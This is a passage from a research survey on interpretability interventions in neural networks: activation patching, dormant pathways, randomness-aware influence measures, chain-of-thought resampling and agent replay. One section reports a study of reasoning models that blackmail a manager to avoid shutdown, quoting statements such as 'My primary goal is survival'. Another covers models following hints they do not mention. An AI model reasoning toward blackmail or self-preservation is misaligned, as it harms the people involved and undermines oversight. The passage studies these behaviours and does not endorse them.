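| Class B, second case, shifted towards A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case, with h₁ from the first | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

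The two shifted rows come from a common intervention, which adds the average difference between the classes to an activation. Both shifts change the answer to A, as the analyst would hope. In the first case, though, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is silent in every ordinary run. An analyst looking only at the answer would credit a mechanism that the network never uses. (In the second case the change comes through unit 1, which does contribute to ordinary class A answers.)

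The last row applies resampling to the same network. Each of its numbers is an ordinary value, but the network never produces them together, and unit 3 now supplies half the total. Grant and colleagues prove that such combinations are almost unavoidable. If the ordinary activations fill a circle, taking one coordinate from one point and the other from another can give a point up to 41% further from the centre than the circle's edge. Enough swaps will produce a point outside the normal range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, where every combination of values already occurs.

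Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods moved the activations of real networks: shifting activations by an average difference, rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three produced sets of activations that differed from natural ones more than two natural samples differ from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' results wrong.

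The change is harmless if later computations don't depend on it. For example, when a layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 to h doesn't change the result. Whether a change is harmful also depends on what the analyst wants to claim. An auditor who wants to know how a model normally reaches its decisions cares which pathway produces the effect, but an engineer who only wants to steer the model's answers may not care.

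Harm can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the first shifted activation gives class A when a separate context value is at most 0.75, and a third class, C, when it is higher. In ordinary runs, no context value below 1 gives class C. An analyst who tested the intervention only in contexts below 0.75 would see nothing unusual.

### Donors that match the input

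One remedy is to use donors that fit the rest of the input. In the model that predicts a household's saving as income minus spending, giving each household a random donor's income gave an influence of 5. If income and spending are jointly normal, the variance of income among households with the same spending is 100 − 90²/100 = 19. Choosing donors with the same spending as the original household therefore reduces the influence to 19/20 = 0.95, because the replacement no longer creates households that earn far less than they spend.

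Matching the donor to the original prompt makes underestimates worse. A donor that matches on two of the three copies of a bit must also match on the third, so replacing the third copy never changes anything. Close matches can also hide a component that an analyst wants to find. On indirect object identification, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that creating the donor prompt by swapping the two names would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26. One of them ranked second when the donor prompt used three unrelated names. Swapping the names keeps the repetition that these heads detect, so their values hardly change.

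The method also needs a lot of data. Two sentences are unlikely to produce the same values for all of the thousands of numbers in a residual stream, so the analyst has to decide which differences matter, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Distributed alignment search raises the risk of a misleading result, because it searches for whichever direction gives the expected output. A network with three neurons shows how it can go wrong. The first and third neurons both hold the input, the second is always 0, and

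output = 2 × second neuron + third neuron.

On the input 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On the donor input 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. The analyst changes the sum of the first two neurons from 1 to the donor's value of 5 and keeps their difference at 1. The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output, which is twice the second neuron plus the third, is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The replacement didn't change the third neuron, which alone determines the output in normal runs. Instead, it used information from the first neuron, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally 0. The sum therefore appears to be where the network stores its input, even though the network doesn't normally use it to compute the output.

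Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching a direction can succeed in this way, and called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. Liu and Chen (2026) write in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that the two sides disagreed about how often such cases arise in practice. They also cite the reply to explain why some suspicious successes may not be illusions. A network may spread real information over many directions, so a direction that leaves out the most important ones can still carry some of it.

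Studying an ordinary model couldn't settle the dispute, because nobody knows which of its pathways an intervention should use. Liu and Chen therefore built cases with known answers. In four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, they added units that fire only when the network's state goes beyond anything it reaches on the test prompts, so the units don't change the model's normal decisions on those prompts. When an intervention produces a new answer, Liu and Chen can switch the units off to see whether that answer depended on them.

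Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on sentences that the model should continue with "he" or "she", and the search usually found the planted pathway. When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their usual range, they accounted for most of the model's decision in 81% to 100% of the successes. When the researchers barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of attempts, again mostly through planted pathways. On the choice between "is" and "are", where the models' own signal is stronger, the search made little use of the planted pathways in GPT-2 but used them more often in the larger models.

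These results support Makelov and colleagues' claim that a search can find a dormant pathway, but they don't show that such pathways exist naturally. Liu and Chen therefore repeated the test on unmodified models. In Pythia-6.9B, they excluded only the strongest direction in the activations and the one that distributed alignment search normally finds. The search then succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, which fits Wu and colleagues' explanation. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on "is" and "are" did depend on such activity. Liu and Chen call these candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't confirm which mechanism was responsible.

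Standard interventions in the unmodified models looked much safer, with at most 0.8% of successes showing this dependence. An analyst who chooses a component in advance, rather than searching for a direction that works, would activate a dormant pathway only by accident. But the donor prompts in these tests differed from the originals in only one detail, and random donors could cause more conflict.

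### Can a check detect the wrong mechanism?

Some researchers measure how far a patched activation is from ordinary ones. Nadaf's software, for example, flags distant activations and treats them as harmful if they also have a large effect on the output. The weakness of this rule is that a component the model really uses will also have a large effect.

Liu and Chen tested several distance measures on interventions that gave the expected answer. They scored each check by the chance that it rates a random success through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a random genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover the four models and both tasks:

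| Check | Pathway pushes neurons outside their usual range | Every neuron stays in its usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamp later neurons to their usual ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Fit later activity to similar ordinary runs, then clamp | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary activations was often worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from those through the planted pathways, because the genuine ones tended to be farther away. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can succeed through a pathway that favours the expected answer, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

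In the clamping check, the analyst uses ordinary runs that give the same answer to record the range of activity of each neuron downstream of the intervention. The analyst then repeats the intervention while holding those neurons within their ranges. If the model's preference for its answer falls sharply, the answer depended on abnormal activity. This works well in the middle column, but Liu and Chen describe those cases mainly as a sanity check, because clamping does nearly the same thing as switching off the planted units.

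The right-hand column is the harder test. There the pathway spreads over 128 neurons whose values are ordinary individually but abnormal in combination. Fitting the activity to similar ordinary runs helped in most of these cases but did no better than guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on pronouns. Hidden pathways like these also limit what the reassuring results from unmodified models can show. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the visible kind but at most 2.6% of the hidden kind.

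Clamping needs a set of ordinary runs for each possible answer, so it suits a choice between two words better than open-ended text. Later components may also compensate for the clamping, as they do for an ablation. The scores aren't very stable either, since repeating one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed several of them by as much as 0.21.

### Training and testing against false successes

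Another approach is to discourage abnormal activations during the search. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to distributed alignment search for activations that differ from ordinary ones with the same intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the difference without lowering the method's accuracy. They acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when the difference is smaller. This is a concern because in Liu and Chen's tests, false successes were often closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were.

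Liu and Chen instead penalized abnormal activity in later layers. On pronouns in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mainly through visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty didn't fix the search when the genuine directions were unavailable, and 92–100% of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathways. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on the larger models.

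Testing on new examples helps detect overfitting. Shah and colleagues' test on unseen groups shows whether a set of weights predicts new ablations, and testing on new prompts can reveal that a direction works only on the prompts used to find it. Neither test establishes that an intervention used the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen evaluated every intervention on prompts not used in the search, and the planted pathways still worked.

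New prompts are more informative when they change the context as well as the examples. In Grant and colleagues' extended example, testing context values between 0.75 and 1 would reveal the switch to class C. They recommend such tests but note that nobody can check every possible context.

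## How is influence measured when the system is random?

If a deterministic program's output changes after a replacement, the replacement must be the cause. Language models usually sample each token from the probabilities they compute, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers even without a replacement.

Suppose a lender uses a language model that reads a written summary of an applicant's finances and answers "yes" or "no". For one applicant, it answers yes in 70% of runs. Two independent runs then disagree with probability

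2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

An analyst who swaps in another applicant's summary and counts changed answers would measure an influence of 0.42 even if the summary had no effect on the model's answers. The formula for ι also gives 0.42 if the randomness in the two runs is independent.

There are three common ways to correct for this. The analyst can subtract the disagreement rate of unaltered reruns, compare the distributions of answers with and without the replacement, or use the same random numbers in both runs. To compare distributions, the analyst can use KL divergence or the total variation distance,

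TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|,

which for a yes/no answer is just the change in the probability of yes. The table applies all three to two donors, one whose summary lowers the probability of yes to 0.4 and one whose summary raises it to 0.9:

| | Summary unchanged (0.7) | First donor (0.4) | Second donor (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with an independent unaltered run | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
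| Disagreement minus the rerun rate | 0 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from the original answers | 0 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Changed answers with shared random numbers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Subtracting the rerun rate is the simplest correction, but it can give a negative influence. This happens with the second donor, which makes the model more certain of its usual answer, so runs with and without the replacement disagree less often than two runs without it. If the original probability of yes is p and the new one is q, the corrected figure is (q − p)(1 − 2p). When p is 0.5, this is zero for every donor. A better baseline is the average of the rerun rates with and without the replacement. Subtracting that leaves (p − q)², which is 0.09 for the first donor and 0.04 for the second.

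Comparing distributions avoids this problem, but the analyst has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Two sets of 100 runs from an unaltered 70/30 model differ on average by about 0.05 in total variation and about 0.01 in KL divergence. The analyst therefore still needs a noise baseline, which can be measured by comparing two sets of unaltered runs. KL divergence can also be infinite if one of the original answers never appears in the altered runs.

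The analyst should also compare the distributions for each donor separately and then average the results, because pooling the answers lets opposite effects cancel, as they did in the lender's approval rate. The total variation for the two donors here averages 0.25, but it falls to 0.05 if their answers are pooled first.

### Reusing the random numbers

A program can produce a yes/no answer by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and answering yes if the number is below the probability of yes. If both runs use the same number, the first donor's summary changes the answer only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.7.

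For a language model, researchers often use the Gumbel-max trick. The program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution for every token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. This method still picks each token with its usual probability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the same random numbers after an intervention, so the pick changes only if the new token has become more likely relative to the original one.

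Sharing random numbers also saves runs. To estimate the drop from 0.7 to 0.4, the analyst averages the differences between paired answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Each difference has a variance of 0.45 with independent random numbers and 0.21 with shared ones, so sharing them requires fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision. *Cord* (2026) proves a similar result for two settings drawn at random from the same distribution. If m(u) is the average result with random numbers u, sharing them reduces the variance by 2 Var(m(u)), which can't be negative.

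*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an intervention, which gives a new distribution of outputs, from a counterfactual, which is what one particular run would have produced under the intervention with the same sampling noise. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to know whether they would have been approved if something had been different is asking about a counterfactual. The paper also shows how to infer noise that could have produced an existing text.

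How often the answer changes when the random numbers are kept the same depends on how the program uses them. Suppose the probabilities of "approve", "refer" and "reject" change from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the program divides the range from 0 to 1 among the answers in that order, the same random number gives a different answer 40% of the time. If it puts "reject" before "refer", the figure is 20%, and the Gumbel method gives about 27%. The figure can never be lower than the total variation, which is 0.2 here. All three versions produce the same distributions, so nobody could tell them apart by testing outputs.

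Long texts are also difficult because, once the two runs differ by a word, the same random numbers are used to select from different continuations. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves this problem to future work. Reusing the random numbers can still help keep the texts similar, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this when generating versions of a student's writing that would earn a different score.

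### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each sentence is an intermediate value, because the model reads it when it writes the rest, and the final answer is the decision. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's influence as follows:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, generate the rest 100 times, and record the final answers.
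2. Keep only the text before the sentence and generate the rest 100 times, so that each run writes its own replacement.
3. Discard the runs whose replacement means much the same as the original. Another model converts sentences into vectors for this comparison, and the cutoff is the median similarity in the dataset.
4. Calculate the KL divergence of the remaining answers from the answers in step 1.

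The replacement is generated from the same prompt and preceding text, so it fits them better than a value from a random donor would. Both sets of runs regenerate everything after the sentence, which prevents the randomness of later sentences from being counted as influence.

Step 3 resembles dividing ι by its ceiling. Suppose the model writes an equivalent sentence in 90% of reruns and gets the right answer in 80% of those. In the other 10%, it writes something different and gets the right answer 20% of the time. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 74% without the filter and to 20% with it, but the filter leaves only about 10 of the 100 runs for the estimate. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure is unreliable when fewer than 10 replacements differ from the original sentence. The measure also pools the remaining answers, so a sentence can score near zero if half of its replacements help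 and half do harm.

They tested DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 10 maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 144 sentences in length. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that reconsidered an earlier step, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern on the same problems.

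An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most. The two methods disagree because a calculation can be necessary for the answer even when the model was bound to write it once it had chosen a plan.

In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning was initially leading to 20, because each base-16 digit takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first of those binary digits is a zero that doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching 19 rose sharply after the 13th sentence of its reasoning, which proposed converting the number to decimal first. The model hadn't started the conversion at that point, so forcing it to answer immediately didn't reveal the sentence's importance.

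The same runs can measure the influence of one sentence on another. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability of a later sentence proposing to recheck each step. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s reduced the probability of one later check by 0.22.

The evidence comes from only a few problems, which Bogdan and colleagues chose because the model's answers to them varied. On a problem that the model nearly always solves, few sentences could have much measurable influence on the answer.

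### Sentences that come back

A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, so the final answer barely changes even if it depends on the idea. Backup components can hide the effect of an ablation in a similar way. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, use a resilience score to measure how persistently an idea returns. They resample from a sentence, find the closest match in the new text, resample again from that match, and count the rounds until the idea disappears. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, repeats the earlier comparison using only runs in which the idea never returns.

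They applied both to a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. The original importance measure gave similar scores to every type of sentence. Counterfactual++ gave higher scores to sentences that formed a plan and only about 0.001 to 0.003 to statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival". Self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

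The high score for plans is less informative than it looks, because the second measure selects runs by what happens after the intervention. For example, a model might choose at random, late in its reasoning, whether to blackmail someone, and then write down a plan if it chose blackmail. Deleting an earlier statement of the plan would have no effect. But none of the runs in which the plan never returns would include blackmail, so the deleted sentence would appear to fully determine whether the model blackmails.

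This selection would tend to create an effect, so the low score for self-preservation is better evidence. Macar and colleagues call this low score a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation drives the models' behavior, since a model's internal states may differ from what it writes.

### Writing a replacement by hand

Earlier researchers often edited chains of thought by inserting their own sentences. Macar and colleagues compared this with sampling many sentences from the model at the insertion point and picking one with the desired meaning, such as doubt or concern about ethics. They also tried inserting sentences from other models and from the same model's other runs.

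Resampled sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100%, whereas the other kinds had effects close to zero. The model may be very unlikely to produce a handwritten sentence at that point, and it often ignores the sentence or quickly returns to its previous reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, the text that followed showed no reaction to 24.5% of handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

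This doesn't fully explain the difference in final decisions. The plan in the text changed almost as often after handwritten sentences (64.7%) as after resampled ones (67.4%). A resampled sentence may also mention details of the situation that a stock phrase leaves out, in which case the two insertions differ in content. An analyst studying the effect of the model's own reasoning should resample, but someone who plans to insert a fixed warning into every chain of thought should test that exact warning, even if it has little effect.

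### Hints that the model doesn't mention

A hint in the prompt can affect a model's answer by changing the reasoning text or by changing how the model continues a given text. Macar and colleagues isolated the first effect. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and chose 40 questions on which an incorrect hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and generated the rest 100 times.

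Copying more sentences made the model give the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint therefore seems to bias many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole response fixed, changes the prompt, and compares the model's next-token probabilities at every position. Once the response exists, the comparison requires no sampling, so it has no sampling noise. If the responses come from the original prompt, summing the KL divergences across positions and averaging over responses gives the KL divergence between the distributions of whole responses under the original and changed prompts. This total includes differences in wording that don't affect the answer.

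Their prompts described a real person's dilemma and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Adding "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think" lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. A keyword search of 500 responses from each model found that only 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's mentioned the suggestion, though the search may have missed some mentions.

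Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit activations so that the model's probabilities matched those under the other prompt. The most important edits were often at the question and at tokens with little meaning, such as spaces and line breaks. Patching these places in the original model with activations from the other prompt removed 16.2% of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, much more than patching the same number of random tokens did. More than 80% of the difference remained, and the experiment covered only one kind of suggestion.

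### Replaying an agent's steps

An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. To find the step that caused a failure, Shah's method redraws one action from the same model and lets the agent continue. Because later actions are also random, earlier steps can look more important than they are.

Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides with probability 0.5 to issue an improper refund, and then sends a confirmation. In the run under investigation, it issued the refund. Redrawing each step gives these results:

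| Restart from | Chance of a refund | Drop from the observed run |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confirmation | 1 | 0 |

The greeting seems to matter only because restarting there also redraws the decision. Shah therefore blames the last step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. Comparing each restart with the next, as Bogdan and colleagues do for sentences, gives the same answer here, with 0 for the greeting and 0.5 for the decision, without requiring the analyst to choose a single step.

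When a failure requires two bad steps, Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them. In a simulated case, the method gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal shares. Shah validated the method only on simulations with known causes. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds that intervening on a step can prevent a failure even if that step is not the failure's earliest cause.

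### One agent's influence on another

When several agents work together, the intermediate value can be a message. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which fixes the history up to a decision, samples alternative messages or actions for one agent, and compares the outcomes. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) measures how a message changes the probability the receiver gives each possible answer, keeping the task and earlier conversation the same.

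*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) instead inserts one of two standard messages into 38,400 saved decisions. Standard messages make the decisions easier to compare, but they may differ from anything the partner would have written.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, come closest to resampled influence. They studied agents that pass internal activations to each other instead of text. They replaced the sender's message with one that it produced for a different problem of similar length, and measured the change in the receiver's predictions with a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Repeated identical runs supplied the noise baseline. They also removed the message entirely, which lets them split its effect on accuracy into two parts:

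| Model and test | Adding a message about another problem | Switching to the right message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, school maths | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |

The figures are in percentage points. In the first row, receiving any message made the smaller model less accurate, but the right content made up for most of the loss. In the last row, more than half of the improvement came from messages about a different problem, so the total overstates how much information the receiver got about the problem it was solving. These tests used only 60 to 100 problems each, which may be why the first two rows have opposite signs.

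Agents can also change their answers without seeing any other agent's response. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions, and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing the others' responses. They also made agents that were about to change their answers respond immediately, before writing any new reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of the changes during debate and 22.3% of the changes made alone. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

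Batra and colleagues conclude that the reasoning an agent writes after reading its peers' output often elaborates a decision it has already made. But inserting reasoning about an unrelated question before the forced answer reduced Qwen's gap from 43.0 points to 4.6. The agent therefore leans strongly toward its early answer, but other text can still change it.

Debate was only slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' initial answers. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. In longer debates, the agents' errors became so closely correlated that three votes provided little more information than one.
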